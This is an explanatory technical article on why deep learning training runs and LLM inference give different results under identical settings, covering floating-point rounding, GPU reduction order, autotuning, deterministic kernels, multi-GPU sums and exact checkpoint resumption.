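# Nondeterminism in deep learning: why identical training runs and identical prompts give different results, and how to measure and control it

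## Why two identical runs give different numbers

A program is nondeterministic if it can produce different outputs on different runs with the same inputs and settings. Training a neural network twice from the same code and data usually produces two different networks, and asking a language model the same question twice may produce two different answers, even with every intentionally random step switched off. The strictest test of repeatability is whether two results are bitwise identical, meaning equal in every stored bit, so a difference in the last digit of a single number is enough to fail it.

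A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a program runs a small group of examples (a batch) through it, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through all the data is an epoch, and training often takes many. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and anything else it needs to resume after an interruption. Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of small calculations at the same time. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication.

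A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Separate software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Usually the software picks at random, weighted by these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same text every time, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that it often does not.

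### What a seed fixes

The "random" numbers in these programs come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes each number from an internal state and then updates the state. The sequence looks random but is determined by one starting number, the seed. In NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, seed 0 always gives 0.5488, 0.7152 and 0.6028 as the first three draws. *Pseudorandom numbers*, a page in the manual for JAX, another numerical library, uses this example to show that the seed fixes the sequence of draws, but the order of the calls determines which part of the program receives each draw. A function that adds one draw to twice the next returns 0.5488 + 2 × 0.7152, or about 1.979. If the two calls are swapped, the same seed gives 1.813. Because JAX's compiler can reorder operations, JAX requires the programmer to pass an explicit key to every random function, and the same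 key always gives the same number.

Training uses random draws in four main places, each for a reason that Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, set out:

- The initial weights are random, because neurons that start out equal would go on to learn the same thing.
- The program reshuffles the training data before each epoch, so that the network does not overfit to whatever label happens to come in a run.
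- Data augmentation alters the examples at random (cropping an image, say, or distorting its colours) to make a limited dataset more varied.
- Dropout sets a random part of a layer's inputs to zero at each step, which also guards against overfitting.

All of these draws come from pseudorandom generators, so a programmer can fix them together or one at a time. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a framework for training image classifiers with separate seeds for initial weights, data order and augmentation. If the augmentation seed is fixed and the order seed varies, the network receives the same altered images in a different order. With all three seeds fixed, every run produced the same network.

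*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that a fixed seed gives repeatable results "provided other environmental factors are all the same". On a GPU they often are not, because of how computers add numbers.

### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores a fractional number in floating-point form, which is scientific notation with a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that places the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but keeping only three digits rounds it to 1250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost.

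This loss is deterministic. The IEEE 754 standard prescribes how to round the result of each basic operation. According to an NVIDIA white paper on floating point, any processor that follows the standard returns the same result for the same single addition at the same precision. With three numbers, the result can depend on how the additions are grouped. The computer rounds after every step, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) pass through different intermediate values and can give different results. This property is called non-associativity, and exact arithmetic does not have it.

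An extreme example shows how grouping the same operations differently can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Python's floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant decimal digits, and near 1e20 they are 16,384 apart. Adding 0.1 to 1e20 therefore gives 1e20 again, and subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. In the second version, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

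Neural networks mostly use shorter formats than Python does, which brings the effect down to everyday magnitudes. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores 7 bits of fraction, so the first number it can represent above 1 is 1 + 2⁻⁷, about 1.0078. Anything closer to 1 than half that gap, about 0.0039, rounds back down to 1. Take the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1.0, an example from Yuan and colleagues. If the two small numbers come first they make 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, and adding 1.0 gives 1.0078. If 0.0016 meets 1.0 first, it vanishes in the rounding. Then 0.0027 meets 1.0 and vanishes too, and the answer is 1.0. The same three numbers behave better in formats with more bits:

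| Format | Stored fraction bits | Gap just above 1 | (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1.0 | (0.0016 + 1.0) + 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |

Higher precision shrinks the discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it. Yuan and colleagues also give the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, whose last bit depends on the order of addition even in FP32. The number of possible answers grows quickly with the number of terms. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives), added them in ten thousand random orders, and got 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

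The BF16 example overstates the rounding inside a typical matrix multiplication. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) says that kernels for 16-bit matrices typically keep the running total in FP32, though some recent GPUs allow a few intermediate roundings to 16 bits. The kernel still has to round the final total to BF16 when it stores the result. If the total lies near the midpoint between two BF16 values, a difference in its last FP32 bit can change which way it rounds, and the discrepancy grows by a factor of about 65,000.

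### How a GPU splits a sum

Rounding would not make identical runs differ if every run added its numbers in the same order. A processor that works through a list from left to right keeps the order fixed, but GPUs are fast because they do many additions in parallel, and the order can then change from run to run.

A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum. The white paper from NVIDIA gives a small example, the dot product of two four-element vectors, which requires adding four products, p₁ to p₄. A simple loop computes ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄. A parallel version computes (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄), so that two workers can do the inner additions at the same time. Because the additions are grouped differently, the last bits of the two results may differ, even though both comply fully with the standard.

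Real kernels do the same on a larger scale. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pairwise scheme. The GPU divides the list among blocks of threads, where each thread executes the kernel's instructions. Within a block, each thread adds one number from the first half of the block's share to the matching number from the second half. This halves the count, and the block repeats the step until one number is left. For eight numbers, the first round produces x₁ + x₅, x₂ + x₆, x₃ + x₇ and x₄ + x₈. The second round adds the first of these sums to the third and the second to the fourth, and the third round gives the total. All threads in a block finish each round before any starts the next, so the order of additions is fixed up to this point.

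The blocks, however, have no such common waiting point inside a kernel, so the programmer has to choose another way to combine their partial sums. The easiest is an atomic add, an instruction that lets a thread add its number to a shared memory cell without interference from other threads. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is included in the total, but not the order in which the contributions are added, so that order can vary between runs.

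*Deterministic Atomic Buffering*, by Chou, Ng and colleagues, gives an example in which three threads add 1.00, 0.555 and −0.555 to the same memory cell, using three-digit decimal arithmetic that rounds up. If the threads add their numbers in that order, the first two make 1.56 and the total is 1.01. If the thread with 1.00 goes last, the other two cancel first and the total is 1.00. The order depends on things programmers don't control, such as whether the data a thread needs is still in the chip's fast memory, which depends on what earlier kernels left there.

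To measure the effect on long sums, Shanmugavelu and colleagues added lists of random numbers in 64-bit precision, first in the stored order and then in a random order, as a race would produce. For a million numbers, the two totals differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ in one trial and 4 × 10⁻¹³ in another. Differences this small can matter, because some tests of the chemistry program CP2K allow an error of only 10⁻¹⁴ in quantities such as energy. The problem also occurs on ordinary processors. When the same researchers repeated a parallel sum ten times on one, they got five different values, all beginning 2.35425486388897 × 10⁻⁷. When they forced the threads to add in order, all ten runs gave the same value.

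The sum can be made deterministic and still run in parallel. In one deterministic version that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested, each block writes its partial sum to its own place in memory and then adds 1 to a shared counter. When a block brings the counter to its final value, all the others have finished, and that block adds up the partial sums in order of position. The blocks still update the counter in an unpredictable order, but this doesn't affect the result, because the counter holds whole numbers, which add exactly, and the floating-point additions always happen in the same order.

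Such methods are now so common that, according to Thinking Machines, most neural network operations can avoid atomic adds with almost no loss of performance. The notable exception in language models is the backward pass of attention. Attention relates each token to the others, and the backward pass is the half of a training step that computes how to adjust the weights. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists its fast attention kernel, FlashAttention, as deterministic in the forward pass but nondeterministic by default in the backward pass, because of atomic adds. Racing threads are therefore a much bigger concern when training a language model than when using one.

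### When the software picks a different split

The order of a sum can also change without a race. A tree reduction gives the same bits every time as long as the tree stays the same. NVIDIA's white paper notes that changing the number of threads per block changes how the additions are grouped, and software often chooses that number at run time.

Autotuning can make two identical runs give different numbers. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network operations, has several algorithms for convolution, the basic operation of image networks, and which is fastest depends on the sizes involved and on the GPU. When the optional benchmarking feature is on, the library times several candidates the first time it encounters a given size and uses the fastest for the rest of the run. These timings fluctuate, and PyTorch's documentation warns that the choice may differ between runs "even on the same machine".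 Two runs that use different algorithms can give different results even if each algorithm is perfectly repeatable.

Changing the shape of the input has a similar effect. Suppose one program multiplies a stack of matrix pairs in a single call, and another multiplies only the first pair. The result for the first pair is mathematically the same in both programs, but the PyTorch page on numerical accuracy states that the bits may differ, because the underlying libraries may organise the work differently for the whole stack. This matters to anyone using a shared language model, since the number of other requests processed alongside theirs changes the shape of the input.

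The two causes need different fixes. A kernel that adds numbers in a fixed order eliminates the race. Such a kernel doesn't by itself fix a shifting choice of split, so the programmer also has to keep whatever drives that choice constant or prevent it from affecting the result. Getting identical bits from a thousand runs of a kernel on one input rules out only the race, so it doesn't show that the system is deterministic.

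### Algorithmic randomness and implementation noise

Researchers sort these sources into two kinds. Designers introduce algorithmic randomness on purpose, through initial weights, shuffling, augmentation and dropout. Implementation noise is a by-product of making software and hardware run fast. Pham and colleagues made roughly this distinction in 2020, and Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues adopted it in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, tracing implementation noise to the order in which floating-point numbers accumulate. Fixing every seed removes the algorithmic randomness but not the implementation noise, and Pham and colleagues found that networks trained this way still differed in accuracy.

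In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% either did not know that implementation-level variation existed or were unsure whether it did.

The distinction between seeded randomness and implementation factors is useful, but the two overlap. Deep learning libraries often prepare training data with several processes at once and deliver it in the order the processes finish, so the network can receive its examples in a different order even when the seed for the order is fixed. Pham and colleagues count this as an implementation factor, though it has nothing to do with rounding. Zhuang and colleagues point out that shuffling the data changes the order of the sums taken over examples, so a new data seed also brings new rounding errors. Even when the entire dataset is used as a single batch, where the order of the examples makes no mathematical difference, changing that order can change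 the result.

The terminology is inconsistent here too. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) use the same division as Pham and colleagues but list the choice of seed as an implementation factor, because it belongs to how one runs an algorithm and not to the algorithm itself. It seems simpler to classify everything a seed can control as algorithmic.

Reinforcement learning has more sources of nondeterminism than some other kinds of training. The network learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards, and both the environment and the network's exploratory moves may be random. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) trained a network to play an Atari game, giving each of these sources its own random number generator and seed. They also switched on deterministic GPU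 operations and compared the weights of separate runs at intervals during training. The weights were identical when the runs used the same machine.

### What counts as getting the same result

Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same program with the same seeds on a second machine and got different learning curves. They therefore distinguish a deterministic implementation from replicability. A deterministic implementation is a program that always produces identical outputs for a given input under fixed experimental conditions, including the hardware and software versions. Replicability is the ability to repeat an experiment exactly, with the same quantitative results, and it requires both a deterministic implementation and the original conditions. Reproducibility, in their usage, is the looser goal of repeating an experiment with minor differences and reaching the same qualitative result. Other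 authors use these terms differently, so readers may need to check each paper's definitions.

Identical runs can give different numbers on different hardware because another GPU may split its sums differently or offer different instructions. The fused multiply-add, for example, computes x × y + z with one rounding instead of two. NVIDIA's white paper illustrates the difference with x² − 1 for x = 1.0008, computed to five significant digits. The exact answer is 0.00160064, but rounding twice gives 0.0016000 and rounding once gives 0.0016006. Both results are correct under the floating-point standard, and whether a program uses the fused version depends on the chip and the compiler. PyTorch does not guarantee fully repeatable results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

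Reproducing a sum exactly across different GPUs is more demanding than repeating it on one GPU. NVIDIA's CUDA Core Compute Libraries offer three levels of reproducibility for sums. The loosest permits atomic adds, so its result may vary from call to call. The default adds numbers in a fixed tree and gives identical results on the same GPU with the same launch settings. The strictest gives identical results on different GPUs by sorting the numbers into a fixed set of bins by size before adding them. For large sums on one recent GPU, it takes 20% to 30% longer. These options currently cover only reductions, so they don't make a whole training run reproducible across GPUs.

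Bit-for-bit identical results are neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the same scientific conclusion. Coakley and Gundersen argue that a deep learning method's performance is a distribution, not a single value, because each new seed produces a new network with a new score. A single run is one draw from that distribution. If a researcher happened to use a lucky seed, a colleague who repeats the run bit for bit will get the same high score and learn nothing about the method's average performance. To estimate that average, the colleague has to let the randomness vary and train several times.

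Exact repetition also helps researchers find out why they can't reproduce a result. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a published false positive that nobody else can reproduce. If the original experiment isn't replicable, other researchers can only guess whether they made a mistake, missed an undocumented detail, or got a different result by chance. A replicable experiment lets them rerun the original, get the same number, and change one thing at a time until the result disappears.

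## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

A training run repeats bit for bit only if every step does the same arithmetic on the same numbers in the same order. To ensure this, a programmer first fixes the software and hardware, then the random draws and data order, then the kernels, and finally the way several GPUs combine their results. Skipping each of these causes a different symptom, which helps identify what was missed.

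PyTorch and JAX both have settings for most of this. JAX compiles its GPU programs with XLA. The flags in the right-hand column come from the documentation of OpenXLA, the project that develops XLA.

| Step | PyTorch | JAX on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | `torch.manual_seed`, `random.seed`, `np.random.seed` | an explicit key for every random function |
| Parallel data loading | `worker_init_fn` and `generator` in `DataLoader` | depends on the data library |
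| Autotuning | `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | `--xla_gpu_autotune_level=0`, or saved tuning results |
| Kernels | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` and `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops` |

### The environment and the seeds

The GPU model, the driver and every library version have to stay the same. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results even between two commits, or between a CPU and a GPU with the same seed. *Deterministic training*, a page in the manual of the RETURNN training toolkit, quotes NVIDIA's guarantee for its cuBLAS library, which handles matrix multiplication. Every run gives the same bits if the GPUs have the same architecture and number of multiprocessors (the units that execute blocks of threads), but a new version of the library may change them.

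If two machines each give repeatable results but the results don't match, their environments probably differ, though version numbers don't always show how. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Keras, a simplified interface to the TensorFlow framework. With recent versions, importing Keras directly and importing it through TensorFlow each gave a repeatable network, but the two networks differed. AMD's guide for its own GPUs, *Determinism and reproducibility*, recommends using the same container image (a packaged copy of the whole software environment) and logging the full configuration of every run.

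The next step is to seed every random number generator. A typical PyTorch program has at least three (PyTorch's, NumPy's and Python's own), and NumPy also lets libraries create private generators that the global NumPy seed doesn't reach. People tend to forget that Python's hash function also changes each time a process starts, so anything that depends on it, such as the order of a set of file names, can change too. The variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` fixes the hash function, but verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* points out that it must be set before the process starts.

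A missing seed usually shows up early. If the initial weights differ between runs, the generator that drew them had no fixed seed. If the weights match but the first batch doesn't, the cause is shuffling or augmentation. If both match but the first loss (the measured error) differs, dropout is a likely cause.

Giving each source of randomness its own generator also helps. If they share one, every extra draw shifts all the later draws. Someone who adds a dropout layer may then also change the order of the data, and can't tell which of the two changed the result.

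Chen and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at Huawei who disliked fixed seeds. Testers wanted the randomness because it exposes more bugs, but it also kept them from reproducing the bugs they found. The researchers therefore recorded the random bytes that the operating system supplied during one run and fed the same bytes to the next. This needed no change to the training code, and the recordings took up 13 to 38 kilobytes.

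### The order of the data

PyTorch's `DataLoader` can prepare batches in several worker processes, each with its own random state. The documentation recommends giving the loader its own seeded generator and a function that runs when each worker starts, which seeds NumPy and Python's `random` module from the seed PyTorch gave that worker. Without these, two runs may load the same images in the same order but crop them differently.

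Seeds don't control which data-loading worker finishes first, so the order of the batches can still vary. According to an older NVIDIA page, one of the company's TensorFlow-based training tools fixes this by using only one worker in deterministic mode, which loses the speed of parallel loading.

A better approach is to make each batch's contents depend only on its position. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-weight language model so that outsiders can repeat any single step. They defined the training text as one numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. With R GPUs, window m goes to GPU number m mod R. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU loads a window, but not which windows belong to a step.

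### The kernels

A distinctive symptom of autotuning is that repeated calls within one process can agree while a new process gives different numbers. This happens in PyTorch because it keeps the algorithm it has chosen for a given size until the process ends. XLA chooses when it compiles the program. OpenXLA attributes the changing choices to microsecond timing differences, which arise when the chip heats up, changes its clock speed or shares the host with other work.

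The simplest remedy is to switch autotuning off, but the program then misses the fastest kernels. XLA also lets a programmer tune once, save the choices and reuse them. The flag `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss` stops compilation if an operation has no saved choice, so XLA can't silently tune again.

Even when the choice of kernel is fixed, results can still vary if that kernel uses atomic adds. PyTorch's `use_deterministic_algorithms` switches to a deterministic kernel where one exists and raises an error where none does, while `cudnn.deterministic` affects only convolutions. Some matrix operations also need the workspace setting shown in the table, according to PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*. The same page lists operations that still raise errors, including running totals of floating-point numbers on a GPU. Attention needs separate handling because PyTorch chooses among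 several implementations while the program runs, not all of which are deterministic.

The error can be inconvenient, but it shows which operation is nondeterministic. In the PyTorch forum thread *Cant have reproducible results with GPU*, a user had confirmed that two runs received exactly the same batches, yet test accuracy varied by about 5% on a GPU. Runs on a CPU matched exactly. With the deterministic setting on, the program stopped with an error that identified the backward pass of three-dimensional average pooling, an operation that replaces neighbouring values by their mean. PyTorch can also print a warning and continue, but the run may then contain a nondeterministic operation, so the error is the better choice for anyone who needs identical bits.

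XLA's flag for excluding nondeterministic operations likewise halts compilation if an operation has no deterministic version. The flag's effect on autotuning seems to have changed. Sergachev introduced it in *Add new flag xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops* so that programmers could exclude nondeterministic operations and still autotune, but OpenXLA's current page lists disabling live autotuning among the flag's effects.

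### Several GPUs

When several GPUs train one network, each computes gradients for its own share of the batch. A gradient measures how the error would change if a weight changed. The GPUs then add up their gradients, and the order of addition can affect the result, just as it can inside a kernel.

NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, adds gradients in an order that depends on the number of GPUs and on how it routes data between them. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients one after another on a single device, the total matched NCCL's to about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit. They replaced NCCL's sum within each machine with two steps. The GPUs first exchange their contributions, which involves no arithmetic and so no rounding, and then each GPU adds those it received in order of GPU number. Between machines, the software adds the machines' totals in fixed pairs and then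 adds the results.

Most programmers don't write their own communication code, so they keep the number of GPUs and the division of work constant. AMD warns that changing either can change the results even if everything else stays fixed. Each GPU first sums over its own examples, so a different number of GPUs groups those examples differently. On its older page, NVIDIA also turns off tensor fusion, a feature of the communication library Horovod that bundles several gradients into one transfer. When there is a fault at this stage, each GPU's own gradients match between runs but their sum doesn't.

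### Finding the first difference

Training twice and comparing hashes of the weights at regular intervals shows whether a run repeats bit for bit. A hash is a short value computed from all the bits of its input, and in practice changing any bit changes the hash. Comparing accuracy is a much weaker test, because two different networks can have the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues used a stricter test, which required equal predictions on every test example and equal losses in every epoch, but it doesn't compare the weights themselves.

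If the hashes match at step 1,000 and differ at step 2,000, the programmer reruns the steps in between and hashes each one. Donaghy and colleagues include the batch, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's state (the numbers it keeps from one step to the next) in each step's fingerprint. With a separate hash for each of these, the first mismatch shows where to look. A different batch points to the data loader. If the batch, the weights and the loss all match but the gradients don't, the fault is in the backward pass.

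The programmer can find the nondeterministic operation by running the suspect step repeatedly from the same weights and batch and comparing the results layer by layer. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested attention this way in *DASH*, using ten identical backward passes. The largest difference in any gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ or 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the ordinary kernel, depending on the type of attention, and was exactly zero with the deterministic kernel.

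Chen and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, twice without seeds. The two networks scored 99.16% and 98.64% and disagreed on 48 of 2,500 test images. The researchers then logged every system call and library function and compared the log with lists of known sources of nondeterminism. They found requests for random bytes and a function called `bias_add`, whose varying results they traced to atomic adds. After they replayed the random bytes and replaced the function, the runs matched.

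A log of this kind identifies possible sources of nondeterminism, not all of which make runs differ. In the group's later comparison, LeNet-5 runs with fixed seeds agreed on every prediction even with the original `bias_add`. The 48 disagreements therefore seem to have come from the random draws alone. Larger networks did need the replacement kernels.

Two matching runs are weaker evidence of determinism than two differing runs are of nondeterminism, because threads may happen to finish in the same order twice or an autotuner to pick the same kernel. It helps to start the runs as separate processes and repeat the comparison a few times.

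### Why the backward pass is harder

Many of the nondeterministic operations are in the backward pass, and `bias_add` shows why. A bias is a single weight that a layer adds to one of its outputs for every example. The forward pass does one addition per output, so the order of additions can't vary. In the backward pass, each of those outputs contributes to the gradient of the same bias, and the kernel must sum these contributions. RETURNN lists the gradient of the bias addition among its nondeterministic operations. More generally, when the forward pass uses a number in many places, the backward pass must sum one contribution from each place.

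Attention has the same problem on a larger scale. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. A token's output is an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. In the forward pass, one block of threads can process a group of queries against all the keys by itself, in a fixed order.

In the backward pass, the gradient of a key or value is a sum over queries, while the gradient of a query is a sum over keys. FlashAttention gives each multiprocessor a group of keys, so the sum for each key or value stays on one multiprocessor. But every multiprocessor then holds part of the sum for every query, and these parts must be added together in the GPU's global memory, which all the multiprocessors can reach. Dividing the work by queries instead would split the sums for keys and values across multiprocessors in the same way.

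The fast kernel combines the parts of the query gradients with atomic adds. The deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3 makes the multiprocessors add them in a fixed order, so they often wait for one another. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Computing the query gradients in a separate pass avoids the waiting, but the GPU then has to read the keys and values twice. Storing all the parts and adding them later also avoids it, but takes more memory and another kernel.

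DASH keeps the single pass and changes the schedule. Suppose multiprocessors 0 to 3 must each contribute to query blocks 0 to 3. In the FlashAttention-3 schedule, they all begin with block 0, so three of them have to wait to add their contributions. In one of DASH's schedules, each multiprocessor begins with the block that has its own number, then moves to the next block, returning to block 0 after block 3. They always work on different blocks, so none has to wait. Block 0 receives its contributions from multiprocessors 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, on every run.

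Qiang and colleagues describe the saving with a simple model. Let n be the number of multiprocessors, m the number of attention heads (parallel copies of attention within a layer), c the time to compute one block and r the time to add its result. The FlashAttention-3 schedule takes

m × n × (c + r) + (n − 1) × r,

and the circular schedule removes the second term. Language models normally use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so almost half of the work disappears. The FlashAttention-3 schedule still takes about as long as before, because gaps open up in every head. The best causal schedule in DASH pairs the multiprocessors' longest tasks with their shortest and takes m × (n + 1) × (c + r) / 2.

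The gains on real GPUs are smaller than the formulas suggest. On NVIDIA's H800, DASH's backward pass ran up to 1.28 times as fast as the deterministic version in FlashAttention-3. The formulas assume that signals between multiprocessors take no time, but they take hundreds of clock cycles. For sequences of 16,384 tokens without a causal mask, the circular schedule was slightly slower than the original. The best causal schedule also needs extra registers, the chip's fastest storage. With larger heads it runs out of them, and a simpler schedule that only reverses the order of the query blocks works better. Over a whole transformer block, which includes the forward pass and other operations, DASH saved about 5% on average.

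Other parts of a language model can be made deterministic with less slowdown. A matrix multiplication needs special care only if the kernel splits a single sum among several blocks of threads. Large training batches usually provide enough separate sums to keep the GPU busy, so there is little need to split one.

### What determinism costs

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, reported a slowdown of about 15% from deterministic cuDNN operations. A year later, Chen and colleagues found that training took between 24% longer and slightly more than twice as long. The largest increase was for a large image network, whose training time rose from 7.1 to 15.0 hours. Replaying the random bytes added no measurable time, so the replacement kernels caused the slowdown.

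The "overhead up to 746%" that Zhuang and colleagues reported is deterministic GPU time as a percentage of ordinary GPU time, so the run took 7.46 times as long, an increase of 646%. They measured it in an unfavourable case, a six-layer test network with large 7 × 7 filters on a P100, a GPU from 2016. The same network took 2.41 times as long on the newer V100 and 1.96 times as long on a T4. For ten widely used image networks on the P100, the factor ranged from 1.01 to 2.11.

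Zhuang and colleagues also tested tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. A TPU's execution is single-threaded and deterministic, so there is no race to remove. With fixed seeds, accuracy didn't vary between runs.

These measurements are several years old and mostly concern image networks. For reinforcement learning with language models, verl's developers currently put the typical loss in overall throughput at 10% to 30% with their widely used training library, and higher if a separate model scores the answers. This includes the slowdown from making text generation deterministic. They recommend the deterministic setting only for debugging, regression testing and research.

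NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* states that its TAO training toolkit has used deterministic convolutions and attention by default since version 7.0.1, although this makes training somewhat slower and uses more memory. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, because it helps engineers find out why a large run became unstable. Published figures for the slowdown vary widely, so it seems reasonable to measure it on one's own network first, and to use deterministic training by default if the slowdown is only a few per cent.

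### The same bits on different hardware

All of these settings give repeatable results on one kind of GPU. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) describes a library that gives identical bits on different CPUs and GPUs. Fixing the order of sums isn't enough, because libraries also compute functions such as the logarithm with different accuracy. RepDL therefore correctly rounds the exact result of each basic function, so only one answer is possible.

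RepDL also fixes the formula for every operation. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts a mean, divides by a measure of spread, multiplies by a weight and adds a bias. A library can instead divide the weight by the spread first, which is algebraically equivalent but rounds differently. RepDL gives each version its own name, so a program always specifies which one it uses.

By default, RepDL adds the terms of each sum one after another, but a layer contains many separate sums that can run in parallel. One layer of the image network ResNet-50 has 802,816 sums per image, far more than the 6,912 cores an NVIDIA A100 has for this kind of arithmetic.

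RepDL supports only FP32. Large networks mostly train in lower-precision formats, and the GPU units that multiply matrices in these formats follow no common standard. Xie and colleagues call RepDL's slowdown mild but give no measurements. Microsoft's code page, *RepDL*, describes the library as a research project for non-production use.

*Verde* (2025) reports that RepOps, a similar library from the company Gensyn, adds an overhead of 300% when training DistilBERT, a small language model, on some hardware. That version worked only on a single GPU. Donaghy and colleagues extended it to 48 GPUs for OPEN-1B and had to remove further differences between chips. For instance, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do the same. The same seed also gives different random numbers on different chips, so RepOps computes each number directly from the seed and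 the number's position.

On one machine with eight GPUs, ordinary PyTorch in BF16 processed 12.2 times as many tokens per second as the reproducible BF16 version. The researchers therefore used 8-bit integers for the matrix multiplications in training, which reduced the gap to 6.8 times, and to 5.2 times on six machines. Part of the remaining slowdown comes from communication, since the fixed-order sum between six machines took 3.54 times as long as NCCL's. Hashing the full state added six seconds per step, about a fifth of the running time on six machines.

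## Resuming a run exactly from a checkpoint

Long training runs are usually interrupted. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková et al., 2025) reports that when Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. After each one, the software loads a checkpoint and continues from there. The resume is exact if every later step produces the same bits as it would have without the interruption.

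Resuming a run exactly requires everything that makes a run repeat from the start, including deterministic kernels, and a checkpoint that contains everything the next step will read. Because resuming starts a new process, an autotuner may pick different kernels unless the programmer has fixed its choices.

### What the checkpoint has to contain

In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) trained a plant disease classifier on Kaggle, which limits session length, so they had to resume the run after interruptions. Their checkpoints held everything in this table except the last item.

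| Part of the state | What happens if the checkpoint lacks it |
|---|---|
| Weights, at full precision | Training continues from rounded weights, or from scratch |
| Optimizer state | The first updates have the wrong size |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | The warm-up starts again, or the rate falls too late |
| Loss scaler | The resumed run may skip updates that the original made |
| Running average of the weights | Training continues correctly, but the averaged model differs |
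| Random generators on every device | Dropout and augmentation differ |
| Position in the data | The network repeats some examples and misses others |
| Samples in flight | Samples that the loader had read but the network had not yet used disappear |

The precision of the saved weights matters because many programs keep two copies of the weights at different precisions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open language models, describes storing weights in FP32 and converting them to BF16 for the forward and backward passes. A checkpoint with only the BF16 copies would lose 16 of the 23 fraction bits of every weight.

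It is easy to restore only part of the optimizer state. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of its square. It moves the weight by roughly the learning rate times m / √v. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so AdamW divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. *K2-Horizon* used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95.

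If the checkpoint is missing AdamW's running averages, m and v, and its step count, t, then at the first step after resuming, the corrected m equals the gradient and the corrected v equals its square. Every weight therefore moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. If the checkpoint is missing only t, AdamW divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.05 (with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95), although neither needs correcting any more. This makes the first update 10 / √20, or about 2.2, times too large.

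Sometimes engineers discard this state on purpose, which is better described as starting a new run from old weights. The largest K2-Horizon model changed to a new data mixture after 210,000 steps, and its second phase started from the weights alone. The learning rate began at a ten-thousandth of its peak and rose over 1,000 steps, which gave the averages time to build up again.

The loss scaler matters mainly for FP16, where small gradients can round to zero. It multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large factor, and the optimizer divides by the same factor before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the scaler lowers the factor and the program skips that update. A new scaler starts from its default factor, which may make gradients overflow at a step where the old scaler had already adapted. Ahmed and Abbas recorded ten skipped updates. They also kept state tied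 to the optimizer from advancing on those steps, since a schedule that counts skipped updates gets ahead of the number of updates applied to the weights.

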